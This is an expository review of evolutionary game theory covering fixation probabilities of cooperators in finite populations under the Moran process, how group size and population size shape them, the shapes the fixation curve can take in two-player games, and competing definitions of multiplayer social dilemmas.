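# Fixation of cooperation in multiplayer social dilemmas: the effects of group size and population size

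## Group games in a finite population

Evolutionary game theory studies how types of behaviour spread when an individual's reproductive success depends on what those around it do. Its best-known equations describe infinitely large populations, in which the share of each type changes smoothly and predictably. In a finite population, chance also matters, and without new mutations it eventually leads one type to fixation, the state in which every individual belongs to that type. Cooperators pay a cost to benefit others, while defectors pay nothing. The fixation probability of a cooperator, ρ_C, is the probability that its descendants take over a population in which all the others are defectors. Most classical results on ρ_C concern two-player games. In games with more players, ρ_C depends on both the number who play together and the size of the whole population, and it can rise or fall with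 either.

Baker's yeast cells with the gene SUC2 secrete invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose. The enzyme works outside the cell membrane, so about 99% of the sugar it releases diffuses away to other cells and the producer captures only 1%, according to *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*. Other strains make no invertase and so avoid the burden of producing it, as MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) explain in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, but they still consume the glucose and fructose. Suppose a culture of N cells contains one producer, and cells share their sugar in groups of n. Would the producer's lineage do better if it shared with two neighbours or with twenty? Would its prospects be worse in a culture of a thousand cells than in a culture of ten?

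The lone producer is a thought experiment, since only about a tenth of strains in nature do not make invertase (Meadows 2010, *The Upside of Slackers*). It is also unclear whether yeast faces a social dilemma, in which cooperating groups get higher payoffs than defecting ones although defectors do better within any mixed group. Wu, Traulsen and Gokhale (2013, *Dynamic Properties of Evolutionary Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*) doubt that it does, because a mixture of the two yeast types gives the population its highest payoff. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025, *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*) make the more basic objection that standard models assume the game is the only source of differences in reproduction, whereas real types may also grow at different rates on their own. The model set out here makes that assumption.

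### Payoffs and random groups

In a symmetric game with two strategies, every member of a group of n chooses from the same two actions, and only the number of cooperators matters, not who they are. Each player has n − 1 co-players, of whom k cooperate. Write a_k for the payoff of a cooperator in that position and b_k for the payoff of a defector. The whole game is then a table with two rows and n columns. As an invented example, take a group of three in which everyone receives a benefit of 5 if at least two members contribute, and in which contributing costs 1:

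| Cooperating co-players, k | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's payoff, a_k | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Defector's payoff, b_k | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Some group activities do not fit such a table directly. Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, give the example of lionesses hunting in packs. Some drive the prey while others lie in ambush, and the hunt is more likely to succeed if each lioness takes her preferred position. But as long as groups form at random, averaging the payoffs over the possible arrangements gives a table in a_k and b_k again.

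Random group formation is what "well-mixed" means: every set of n individuals in the population is equally likely to form a group. Let i be the number of cooperators among the N individuals. A cooperator looking for co-players finds i − 1 other cooperators and N − i defectors, because it cannot be its own co-player. A defector finds i cooperators and N − i − 1 defectors. Nor can the same co-player fill two places in one group. The draw is therefore without replacement, and k follows the hypergeometric distribution, the one that governs coloured balls drawn from an urn and not put back. Writing (m choose k) for the number of ways to pick k items out of m, the average payoffs are

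π_C(i) = Σ_k [(i−1 choose k) (N−i choose n−1−k) / (N−1 choose n−1)] a_k

π_D(i) = Σ_k [(i choose k) (N−i−1 choose n−1−k) / (N−1 choose n−1)] b_k

with k running from 0 to n − 1. Wu and colleagues use these expressions, and the same sampling appears in current work such as *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (2025).

With N = 10 and i = 4, each player in the example has 36 possible pairs of co-players. For a cooperator, 15 of these pairs contain no other cooperator, 18 contain one and 3 contain two, so π_C = (15 × (−1) + 21 × 4)/36 ≈ 1.92. For a defector, 6 of the pairs consist of two cooperators, so π_D = 6 × 5/36 ≈ 0.83. The payoff difference Δπ(4) = π_C(4) − π_D(4) is about 1.08.

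Whether groups are drawn with or without replacement matters in a small population but hardly at all in a very large one. Without replacement, a cooperator has on average (n − 1)(i − 1)/(N − 1) cooperating co-players and a defector has (n − 1)i/(N − 1), so the cooperator has (n − 1)/(N − 1) fewer. This disadvantage grows with group size n and shrinks with population size N. For groups of three, it is 2/9 of a cooperator in a population of ten and about 0.002 in a population of a thousand.

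### One step of the Moran process

The Moran process is usually used to translate payoffs into births and deaths. Patrick Moran introduced it into population genetics in 1958, and game theorists later adapted it. In each step, one individual is chosen to reproduce with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring inherits its strategy. The offspring replaces one of the N existing individuals, each equally likely to die, including the parent. The population size therefore stays constant, and i changes by at most one per step.

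Let f_C and f_D be the fitness of a cooperator and of a defector when there are i cooperators. The number of cooperators rises if a cooperator reproduces and a defector dies, and it falls in the opposite case:

T⁺(i) = [i f_C / (i f_C + (N−i) f_D)] × (N−i)/N

T⁻(i) = [(N−i) f_D / (i f_C + (N−i) f_D)] × i/N

The transition ratio is γ_i = T⁻(i)/T⁺(i) = f_D/f_C, because every factor except the two fitnesses cancels. When γ_i is below 1, the next change in the number of cooperators is more likely to be an increase than a decrease.

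There are two common ways of turning payoff into fitness. The linear rule sets f = 1 − w + wπ, where the selection intensity w, between 0 and 1, fixes how much the game counts against a background fitness of 1. At w = 0 the game is irrelevant and at w = 1 fitness equals payoff. Negative payoffs cause trouble, since fitness must stay positive and w then has an upper limit. The exponential rule sets f = exp(wπ), which is positive for any payoff and any w. It also makes the ratio very simple:

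γ_i = exp(−wΔπ(i))

Cooney, Allen and Veller (2015), in *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process*, concede that the choice of rule is mostly arbitrary. They give one biological reason for the exponential rule: it is the right form when an individual's many interactions each multiply its fitness by a small factor. When w is close to 0, the two rules agree because exp(wπ) is nearly 1 + wπ. Under strong selection, they can differ a lot. At w = 1, payoffs of 1 for defectors and 2 for cooperators give a ratio γ of 0.5 under the linear rule and 0.37 under the exponential rule. Adding 10 to both payoffs raises the linear ratio to 0.92 but leaves the exponential ratio at 0.37.

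The exponential ratio applies to learning as well as birth. In one standard model of imitation, an individual compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model and copies the role model's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(w(own payoff − role model's payoff))). Traulsen and Hauert (2008) show in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that this process has exactly the same γ_i, and hence the same fixation probabilities.

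### The fixation formula

The derivation needs only the step probabilities. Let φ_i be the probability that cooperators take over when there are i of them now. Then φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1, and for every state in between, looking one step ahead gives

φ_i = T⁻(i) φ_(i−1) + [1 − T⁻(i) − T⁺(i)] φ_i + T⁺(i) φ_(i+1)

Cancelling φ_i from both sides and rearranging leaves φ_(i+1) − φ_i = γ_i (φ_i − φ_(i−1)). So each additional cooperator adds γ_i times as much to the chance of takeover as the one before. The first adds φ_1 − φ_0 = φ_1, which is the wanted ρ_C. The second adds γ_1 ρ_C, the third γ_1 γ_2 ρ_C, and so on. All N of these increments must sum to φ_N − φ_0 = 1, and therefore

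ρ_C = 1 / (1 + Σ_j Π_(i≤j) γ_i)

where j runs from 1 to N − 1 and each product multiplies γ_1 up to γ_j.

For a population of three, this is ρ_C = 1/(1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2). If γ_1 = 2 and γ_2 = 1/2, then ρ_C = 1/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.25. Swapping the two values gives 1/(1 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.4. Early advantages and disadvantages affect the fixation probability more than later ones because γ_1 appears in every product, while the last ratio appears in only one.

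In the example game with N = 3, all three individuals always play together. A lone cooperator gets −1 and each defector gets 0. When there are two cooperators, they get 4 each and the remaining defector gets 5. A cooperator's payoff is 1 lower than a defector's in both states, so with exponential fitness and w = 1 both ratios equal e, about 2.72, and ρ_C = 1/(1 + e + e²) ≈ 0.09.

### The neutral benchmark

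The value 0.09 should be compared with a mutant's chance of taking over by luck alone. If payoffs have no effect, every γ_i is 1, the denominator is N, and ρ_C = 1/N. This also follows from symmetry, because one of the N individuals alive now will eventually be the ancestor of everyone, and each has the same chance. By definition, selection favours a cooperator's takeover when ρ_C > 1/N. It does not do so here, since 0.09 is well below 1/3.

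Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, apply this standard to games in which players contribute to a common pool that is multiplied and shared equally. They checked all 12,111 networks of three to eight individuals, with each individual forming a group with its neighbours, and found that cooperation could succeed on all except the fully connected networks. In a fully connected network, every group is the entire population, so the population is well mixed with n = N.

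A second standard compares ρ_C with ρ_D, the fixation probability of a single defector among cooperators. The ratio ρ_D/ρ_C is the product of all the γ_i. As Gokhale and Traulsen (2014), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games*, set out, exceeding 1/N and exceeding the rival's fixation probability are different questions. In the population of three with ratios 2 and 1/2, the product is 1, so both types fixate with probability 0.25 and selection opposes either one as a mutant. With the ratios swapped both fixate with probability 0.4, and selection favours either one. (In large populations under weak selection, the comparison with 1/N becomes the one-third law for two-player games.)

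Fixation probabilities also describe the long run if mutations are rare. Each mutant lineage then dies out or takes over before the next mutant appears, and the population spends nearly all its time with only one type. If mutations in the two directions are equally frequent, the share of time in the all-cooperator state is ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D), as Cooney and colleagues note. With ρ_C = 0.02 and ρ_D = 0.08, the population would consist entirely of cooperators a fifth of the time. Traulsen and Hauert require a mutation rate much smaller than 1/N², roughly because a neutral mutant that takes over needs N(N − 1) steps on average to do so, or 9,900 steps for N = 100. The mutation rate must be far lower still when each type does better while rare, because selection then maintains a mixture and the time to fixation grows exponentially with N. In that case, ρ_C is a poor guide to what an observer would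 see.

### Three dependences

Three curves are easily confused: γ_i against the number of cooperators i, with the game, group size and population size fixed; ρ_C against the population size N, with the game and group size fixed; and ρ_C against the group size n, with the population size fixed. Each can change direction, and all three do in the example game. The numbers below are calculated from the formulas above, with exponential fitness and w = 1.

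For three players the payoff difference in the example is

Δπ(i) = 10(i − 1)(N − 1 − i)/((N − 1)(N − 2)) − 1

In a population of ten, γ_i starts at 2.72 for a lone cooperator, falls to 0.29 at i = 5 and rises back to 2.72 at i = 9. A lone cooperator bears the cost of contributing but produces no benefit. At intermediate i, a cooperator often makes the second contribution that its group needs. When i is close to 9, a defector's group usually has two contributors already, so the defector benefits without bearing the cost. A two-player game cannot produce this fall and rise, because with n = 2 Δπ(i) is linear in i, so γ_i can only rise, only fall or stay constant. With n players, Δπ(i) is a polynomial of degree up to n − 1, so γ_i can change direction when n ≥ 3.

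Population size affects ρ_C in two ways, which *More can be better* (Pires and Broom, 2022) separates for two-player games. Adding an individual adds a term to the sum in the denominator, because there is one more resident to replace, and this always lowers ρ_C. It also changes the ratios in the existing terms, which may fall by enough to outweigh the extra term. If fitness does not depend on who else is present, the ratios all equal some constant γ, the sum is geometric, and ρ = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^N), which always falls as N grows. (Wu and colleagues give the exponent as N − 1, which is a slip, since a neutral mutant would then fixate with probability 1/(N − 1).) A mutant with a constant 10% advantage takes over with probability 0.148 in a population of 10 and 0.091 in a population of 100.

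In the example game the ratios do move:

| Population size N | Neutral benchmark 1/N | ρ_C | ρ_C relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.112 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.136 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.131 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.114 | 1.14 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 1.03 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.75 |

At N = 3 cooperators are behind in every state. In slightly larger populations they are ahead in a middle range of states, and ρ_C rises. Beyond N = 6 they have to pass through more unfavourable states to reach that range. In a population of 30 they are behind until there are five of them, and few lineages get that far. ρ_C peaks below the benchmark and then falls, so a larger population can raise the cooperator's chance without selection favouring the cooperator. Pires and Broom found the same rise and fall in some two-player games, and they suggest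 that ratios which change direction could add further shapes to the eight they list.

The effect of group size is harder to isolate, because changing n also changes the payoff table, and the modeller must choose what to hold fixed. *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas* (Hauert, Michor and colleagues, 2006) divides the benefit of each contribution among all members, so a larger group returns less of it to the contributor, and in its infinite populations larger groups generally favour defection. The example can instead keep its threshold of two contributors, its benefit of 5 to every member and its cost of 1 as n changes. In a population of ten, ρ_C is then 0.070 for pairs, 0.114 for groups of three, 0.069 for groups of four and less than 0.0001 when all ten play together. Of these sizes, only groups of three give a ρ_C above the neutral value of 0.1.

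The sum has nine products whatever the group size, so group size matters only through the ratios. With two cooperators present, γ_2 is 1.56 for pairs, 1.03 for groups of three and 0.78 for groups of four. It falls because each cooperator is more likely to meet the other in a larger group, which makes cooperators less likely to be lost early on. But in groups of four, defectors regain the advantage once there are six cooperators, while in pairs they never do. Cooperation is most likely to fix in groups of three, which improve its early chances over pairs without giving defectors too much of an advantage later. Other assumptions can reverse this pattern. In *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024), where contributions sometimes reinforce one another and sometimes yield diminishing returns, cooperation does poorly in groups of moderate size, and larger groups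 can promote it.

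## Population size and fixation in two-player games

In two-player games, the group size is fixed, so only the population size N can vary. Pires and Broom treated the fixation probability ρ of a single mutant as a function of N and systematically looked for payoffs that make ρ increase with N.

A two-player game has four payoffs. A mutant gets a against another mutant and b against a resident, while a resident gets c against a mutant and d against another resident. (In the notation for group games these are a_1, a_0, b_1 and b_0.) All four are positive and fitness equals average payoff, which is the linear rule with w = 1. With i mutants present, the transition ratio is

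γ_i = [ci + d(N − i − 1)] / [a(i − 1) + b(N − i)]

and the fixation formula is the same as before.

Four different payoffs can be ordered in 24 ways. Swapping the names of the two strategies gives the same game, so there are 12 distinct games, which fall into three types. In a dominance game, one strategy does better against either opponent, as defection does in the prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game, each strategy is the best reply to itself. The usual example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, a hunter who tries it alone gets little, and hunting hares is safe. In an anti-coordination game, each strategy is the best reply to the other. In the hawk-dove game, for instance, hawks fight over a resource and doves give way.

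Pires and Broom proved that ρ always falls as N grows in nine of the 24 orderings. In three more, it fell in every test they ran. In the other twelve, ρ rises with N over some range for at least some payoffs. Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma (c > a > d > b), the best-known social dilemma, are among the three tested cases, so the evidence for them is numerical.

### What one more resident changes

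An extra resident adds a term to the sum in the denominator of ρ and also changes the ratios in the existing terms. With i mutants present, the extra resident adds d to the total payoff of each other resident and b to that of each mutant. This adds d to the numerator of γ_i and b to its denominator, which moves the ratio towards d/b. A ratio above d/b therefore falls, which helps the mutant, and a ratio below d/b rises.

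Theorem 1 covers the payoffs for which no ratio exceeds d/b. These satisfy either a > b and c ≤ d, or a ≤ b and bc ≤ ad. Adding a resident then cannot lower any ratio, so the existing terms in the denominator of ρ grow or stay the same. It also adds a positive term, so ρ falls. This result covers seven of the payoff orderings, including the case of a single hare hunter among stag hunters.

Theorem 2 requires either c ≥ d ≥ b ≥ a, or c < d together with bc ≥ ad and c + d ≥ 2b. Its proof counts the extra individual as a mutant, so it compares γ_i in the smaller population with γ_(i+1) in the larger one. The extra mutant adds c to the numerator of the ratio and a to its denominator. The conditions ensure that this does not lower the ratio, and that a lone mutant in the larger population is never fitter than the residents. The larger population's sum therefore starts with a term of at least 1,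 and each later term is at least as large as its counterpart in the smaller population, so the denominator of ρ again grows and ρ falls. Theorem 2 alone settles one more ordering of the payoffs, and the two theorems together settle the ninth.

Even when ρ falls steadily as N grows, it can start above the neutral benchmark 1/N and end below it. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, prove this for a mutant that is dominated but always outscores a resident it meets (d > b > c > a). Its fixation probability is above 1/N when N is smaller than both (d − a)/(d − b) and (d − a)/(c − a), and below 1/N when N is larger than both.

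When a = 1, b = 2.8, c = 1.2 and d = 3, the mutant lowers its own payoff by 0.2 and its opponent's by 1.8, whoever the opponent is. Biologists call this spite. In a population of two, the mutant earns 2.8 and the resident earns 1.2, so the mutant takes over with probability 0.7. Both critical sizes are 10. The calculated value of ρ is 0.249 at N = 5, above the benchmark of 0.2, and exactly 0.1 at N = 10, equal to the benchmark. In a larger population, each resident plays a smaller share of its games against the mutant, so the harm to each resident shrinks while the mutant's own loss stays the same.

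### The limit of a large population

Whether ρ eventually vanishes depends mainly on how a rare mutant fares. Antal and Scheuring (2006), in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, derived the limits for every type of two-player game. If b > d, a rare mutant in a large population is fitter than the residents, and the early ratios are all close to d/b. The denominator of ρ then approaches the geometric series 1 + d/b + (d/b)² + ..., which sums to b/(b − d), provided the later terms stay small. This gives

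ρ → 1 − d/b

All dominating strategies have this limit, but it can be low. With b = 1.1 and d = 1, a mutant that does better against every opponent still dies out about 91% of the time. If b < d, a rare mutant is less fit than the residents and ρ shrinks exponentially with N. This is true of dominated strategies and of both strategies in a coordination game.

Anti-coordination games can go either way. A rare mutant has the advantage (b > d) but loses it once mutants are common (a < c), and the later ratios may be large enough to dominate the sum. The outcome depends on the average of ln γ over all compositions of the population, from no mutants (x = 0) to all mutants (x = 1):

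I = ∫₀¹ ln( [d + x(c − d)] / [b + x(a − b)] ) dx

If I is negative, ρ tends to 1 − d/b. If I is positive, ρ tends to zero.

Antal and Scheuring replaced a sum with an integral without bounding the error, and later work corrected two of their results. Souza, Ferreira and Neves (2018), in *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies*, showed that in coordination games the error does not vanish as N grows. The original formula has the correct exponential decay but the wrong constant in front of it. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, corrected the borderline case I = 0. For a = e, b = 2e and c = d = 4, the corrected formula gives a limit of 0.167, while the original gives 0.132. Neither correction changes which games have a positive limit when I is not zero.

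### The eight shapes

Pires and Broom found eight ways in which ρ can depend on N. The table lists the payoffs they used to illustrate each one.

| Course of ρ as N grows | Example (a, b, c, d) | Mutants that show it |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to a positive limit | 80, 6, 1, 1.5 | All six dominating strategies; some hawks |
| Falls to zero | 2, 1, 3, 4 | All dominated strategies; all coordination games; five of the six anti-coordination orderings |
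| Falls, then rises to a positive limit | 3, 4, 2, 1 | Five dominating strategies, including defectors in the prisoner's dilemma; five anti-coordination orderings, including hawks and doves |
| Rises to a positive limit | 10, 3, 2, 1 | Three dominating strategies; two anti-coordination orderings with b the largest payoff |
| Rises, then falls to a positive limit | 20, 3, 1.9, 1.1 | Two dominating strategies with a the largest payoff |
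| Rises, then falls to zero | 13, 0.5, 3, 1 | Stag hunters only |
| Falls, rises, then falls to a positive limit | 8, 1.8, 2, 0.9 | The same two dominating strategies with a the largest payoff |
| Falls, rises, then falls to zero | 3, 2, 4, 1.235 | Five anti-coordination orderings; stag hunters |

The same payoff ordering can appear in several rows because the sizes of the payoffs also matter. The shapes with two turns occur at payoff values between those that give simpler shapes. For doves with a = 5.5, b = 5 and c = 6, the integral I is zero when d is about 4.530, and ρ falls and then rises as the population grows. At d = 4.540, I is slightly positive. ρ is almost unchanged in small populations, but it eventually turns down again and goes to zero as the population grows. At d = 4.581, ρ no longer rises at any population size.

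Only the proved results hold for every payoff matrix in an ordering. The other entries come from tests, so the list might be incomplete. Pires and Broom write of "at least" eight shapes.

### Stag hunters and doves

Two cases show how an extra resident can help a cooperative mutant. The stag hunter's game has payoffs a = 13, b = 0.5, c = 3 and d = 1, and the dove's game has payoffs a = 5.5, b = 5, c = 6 and d = 3. The values below come from the fixation formula.

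| Population size N | Neutral benchmark 1/N | ρ, stag hunter | ρ, dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.143 | 0.455 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.148 | 0.341 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.155 | 0.248 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.146 | 0.235 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.112 | 0.283 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.053 | 0.366 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.385 |

In a population of two, the stag hunter gets 0.5 and the hare hunter gets 3. The only ratio is γ_1 = 3/0.5 = 6, so ρ = 1/(1 + 6) = 1/7, or about 0.143. In a population of three, a lone stag hunter still averages 0.5, but each hare hunter plays half its games against the other hare hunter and averages only 2, so γ_1 falls to 4. If there are two stag hunters, they each average 6.75 and the hare hunter averages 3, so γ_2 = 0.444. The denominator is then 1 + 4 + 4 × 0.444 = 6.78, and ρ rises to about 0.148. The denominator is smaller than in the population of two because the drop in γ_1 removes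 2 and the new term adds only 1.78.

In general, ρ rises from N = 2 to N = 3 when

(c + d)/(2b) × [1 + 2c/(a + b)] < c/b

The left side is the sum of the two terms at N = 3, and the right side is the single term at N = 2. Rearranging gives Pires and Broom's Theorem 3, which requires that c exceed d and that a + b exceed 2c(c + d)/(c − d). The stag hunter meets this condition, since a + b is 13.5 and the threshold is 2 × 3 × 4/2 = 12. Only six of the 24 orderings can meet it. Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma cannot, because their a + b is less than 2c and the threshold is always more than 2c. Lowering a to 11 brings the stag hunter's a + b just below the threshold. For N = 2 to 6, ρ is then 0.1429, 0.1411, 0.1417, 0.1418 and 0.1407, a small example of the shape that falls, rises and falls again.

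With the original payoffs, ρ is highest at N = 6. Pires and Broom attribute the early rise to the growing share of a mutant's co-players that can also be mutants. Before fixation, this share is always zero in a population of two, but can reach half in a population of three and four fifths in a population of six. Stag hunters benefit from this more than most because they need one another. But they also need to make up about 5% of a large population before they are fitter than hare hunters. At N = 6 they are less fit only while there is one of them, and at N = 100 they are less fit until there are six. The peak of 0.155 is still below the neutral benchmark. Selection favours the stag hunter's takeover from N = 7, when ρ is already falling, and opposes it again from some point between N = 100 and N = 200.

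Doves benefit from a larger population for the opposite reason. They do well when they rarely meet their own type. With one hawk and one dove, the hawk gets 6 and the dove gets 5. In a large population of hawks, the hawks mostly meet each other and get 3, while a lone dove still gets 5, so γ_1 falls from 1.2 towards 0.6. Up to N = 9, the extra terms in the denominator of ρ outweigh this improvement, and ρ drops to 0.234. From N = 9 to N = 10, the new term adds 0.311 but the eight old terms shrink by 0.327 in total, so ρ starts to rise, approaching 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 as N grows.

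This fall and rise is common in anti-coordination games. Five of the six orderings allow a positive limit, and Pires and Broom found ρ falling steadily to that limit in only one of the five, the one for Hawks. Although these games have been studied for decades, they could find only one earlier paper that mentioned the fall and rise. They suggest that other researchers missed it because they usually assumed weak selection.

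### Why weak selection hides the rise

Pires and Broom lowered the selection intensity w for the dove payoffs and found that the turning point, the population size at which ρ stops falling, increases roughly in proportion to 1/w. When w is small, each ratio is about 1 − wΔπ(i), where Δπ(i) is the average payoff of mutants minus that of residents. Each product contains up to N − 1 such ratios, so its size depends on w and N almost entirely through wN. The turning point therefore comes at a nearly fixed value of wN, about 2.4 for the dove payoffs, which puts it near N = 250 for w = 0.01 and near N = 2,400 for w = 0.001.

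Many studies instead expand ρ to first order in w. Sample and Allen give the expansion for a population of any fixed size:

ρ ≈ 1/N + (w/6N) [N(a + 2b − c − 2d) − (2a + b + c − 4d)]

For the dove payoffs, the expansion is (1 − 1.67w)/N + 0.58w, which falls with N for every w below 0.6. At w = 0.01 it levels off at 0.0058, whereas the full formula falls to a minimum of about 0.013 and then climbs towards 0.019. The expansion is accurate only while wN is small, and the minimum occurs at larger N. A study that takes the limit of weak selection before the limit of large population size will therefore miss the rise, even if it occurs at very small w.

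The rise might matter little if takeovers in such large populations took too long to be seen. Antal and Scheuring showed that at fixed w the average time to fixation grows exponentially with N in anti-coordination games, but only as N ln N in dominance and coordination games. Pires and Broom checked the times at the turning points, letting w shrink as N grows, and found that they grew roughly as N², as they do for a neutral mutant. So a population at the turning point can avoid getting stuck in a mixture of doves and hawks, although at fixed w it will get stuck as N increases much further.

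### The restriction to two players

All these shapes come from transition ratios of a simple kind. Collecting the terms in i gives

γ_i = [d(N − 1) + (c − d)i] / [bN − a + (a − b)i]

which is one linear function of i divided by another. If i is treated as a continuous variable, the derivative has the same sign as

N(bc − ad) + 2ad − ac − bd

This expression does not contain i, so for a given game and population size, γ_i increases over the whole range, decreases over the whole range or stays constant. This also holds under weaker selection, because it only replaces each payoff by 1 − w + w × payoff, and under the exponential rule. Pires and Broom also found all eight shapes under a standard imitation process with an exponential rule, so the shapes are not specific to the linear rule.

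Since γ_i either only increases or only decreases with i, it can cross 1 at most once. A mutant type can therefore be at a disadvantage when rare and an advantage when common, like stag hunters, or the reverse, like doves. In a population that starts with i mutants, a neutral type would take over with probability i/N. Souza and colleagues showed that the actual probability is above i/N for every i, below it for every i, or crosses it exactly once.

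Population size can decide which of these cases applies. In one of Souza and colleagues' examples, with a = 2, b = 2.1, c = 2.2 and d = 1.85, each type has the advantage while rare. At N = 50, selection favours takeover by a single mutant of either type, and the fixation probability curve crosses i/N. At N = 250, selection favours only the first type, and its fixation probability is above i/N for every starting number i.

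This restriction does not apply to games with more than two players, so Pires and Broom suggest that multiplayer social dilemmas might add new shapes to their list.

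## What makes a group game a social dilemma

The two-player social dilemmas are the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the hawk-dove game, which papers on cooperation often call the snowdrift game. A game for n players has 2n payoffs instead of four. Most definitions of an n-player dilemma share two conditions that compare these payoffs, but they differ over a third.

The first condition is that players prefer cooperating co-players, whatever they do themselves:

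a_(k+1) ≥ a_k and b_(k+1) ≥ b_k, for k from 0 to n − 2

In a shared flat, everyone would rather live with people who clean, including those who never clean. The second condition is that full cooperation beats full defection:

a_(n−1) > b_0

People who share a flat are better off if everyone cleans than if nobody does, even counting the work, but they may do better still if only some of them clean. Suppose five people share the flat and one cleaner is enough. A clean flat adds 5 to each person's payoff, and cleaning lowers the cleaner's payoff by 1. The total payoff is then 24 with one cleaner and 20 with five. *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players* (Peña and Nöldeke, 2023) shows that in many group dilemmas, the average payoff is highest when some players defect.

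The third condition is that there is some temptation to defect.

### Two temptations

There are two ways to compare a defector with a cooperator, and Broom, Pattni and Rychtář (2018), in *Generalized Social Dilemmas*, use both. One compares members of the same mixed group. Defectors outdo cooperators there if

b_(k+1) > a_k, for k from 0 to n − 2

The subscripts differ because a defector has one more cooperating co-player than a cooperator in the same group. In the flat, the person who never cleans gets the same clean kitchen as the others and also has a free evening.

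The other compares what one player would get from each action. Switching to defection pays if

b_k > a_k, or equivalently d_k < 0, for k from 0 to n − 1

Here a cleaner would be better off giving up, even though the flat would get dirtier.

The group of three from the first section, with its threshold of two contributors, shows the difference. If two members contribute, they get 4 each and the defector gets 5. If one of the two then stops contributing, the group loses the benefit and that member's payoff falls from 4 to 0. The opposite case cannot occur in a mixed group if players prefer cooperating co-players. Whenever a cooperator would gain by switching to defection, the defectors in the group already earn more than the cooperators, because b_k > a_k and b_(k+1) ≥ b_k together imply b_(k+1) > a_k.

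In a finite population, both temptations affect selection. Compare one cooperator with one defector when there are i cooperators. The cooperator's group includes that particular defector with probability (n − 1)/(N − 1). If it does, the two differ in payoff as members of the same group do. If each plays in a group without the other, both draw their co-players from the same N − 2 individuals, so their average difference is the gain from switching. The payoff difference is therefore

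Δπ(i) = [(N − n)/(N − 1)] × G − [(n − 1)/(N − 1)] × H

where G is the average of d_k and H is the average of b_(k+1) − a_k, both taken over co-players drawn from those N − 2 individuals. In the three-player example with N = 10 and i = 4, G is 1.68 and H is 1, which gives 1.08, the same value as before. When the whole population plays together (n = N), only the comparison within the group counts. This is why cooperators were behind in every state at N = 3. In a very large population, only the gain from switching counts.

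### Strict and relaxed dilemmas

Broom and colleagues call a game a social dilemma if both temptations hold in every possible group, and a relaxed social dilemma if they hold only in some groups. A prisoner's dilemma meets the stricter definition, while stag hunts and snowdrift games are relaxed social dilemmas.

Three players are enough for a relaxed dilemma with no two-player counterpart. In *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which a player loses 0.2 by cooperating when neither or both co-players cooperate. They varied d_1, the gain from cooperating when exactly one co-player cooperates, between −0.3 and 1.4. When d_1 is negative, defection is always the better choice. When it is positive, two cooperators and one defector form an equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy. Defectors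 earn more than cooperators in every mixed group throughout this range, so comparing payoffs within groups is not enough on its own to distinguish the two cases.

Other definitions include different games. The psychologist Robyn Dawes required that switching to defection always increase a player's payoff, which excludes stag hunts and snowdrift games. *Strategically influencing an uncertain future* requires only that defectors do better than cooperators within mixed groups, so it includes both. Martin Nowak, a mathematical biologist, accepted either incentive to defect, even if it exists for only some numbers of cooperators. Peña and Nöldeke find Dawes's definition too restrictive and Nowak's too permissive. In their own definition, players must prefer co-players who cooperate, full cooperation must give players a higher payoff than full defection, and evolution in a very large population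 must be able to settle in a state that does not give the highest average payoff.

Peña and Nöldeke's counterexample to Nowak is a three-player game in which cooperators get 0.5, 1 and 2 with zero, one and two cooperating co-players, and defectors get −0.5, 1.25 and 1.5. The gain sequence from switching to cooperation is 1, −0.25, 0.5, so a player does better by defecting only when exactly one co-player cooperates. In a large population, cooperators have the higher average payoff whatever their share of the population. Cooperation therefore takes over and the average payoff reaches its maximum, so Peña and Nöldeke conclude that there is no dilemma.

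That conclusion depends on the population being large. In a population of three, a lone cooperator gets 0.5 and the defectors get 1.25 each, while two cooperators get 1 each and the defector gets 1.5. With exponential fitness and w = 1, ρ_C is 0.15, less than half the neutral value of 0.33. The broader definition based on mixed groups is more useful for fixation in small populations, since the disadvantage it describes is always part of Δπ(i).

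### When a group gains a member

All these conditions compare groups of the same size. Broom and colleagues added conditions for what happens when someone joins a group, to cover populations in which group sizes vary. Such variation can itself favour cooperation.

An extra defector never helps anyone, so neither a_k nor b_k may rise when n increases by one and k stays the same. Broom and colleagues describe defectors as completely parasitic because they may add costs to a group but bring no benefits. An extra cooperator increases both n and k by one and may help or harm the others. The only restriction is that a new cooperator is never worse for them than a new defector, which follows from the preference for cooperating co-players.

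A newcomer who contributes can help one group and harm another. Suppose members share a pool equally, the first contribution adds 1 to it, and each further contribution adds half as much as the one before. In a group of three with one contributor, each member's share is 0.333. If a second contributor joins, the pool grows to 1.5 and the group to four, so each share rises to 0.375. If the group of three already has two contributors, each share is 0.5, and a third contributor who joins lowers it to 0.438.

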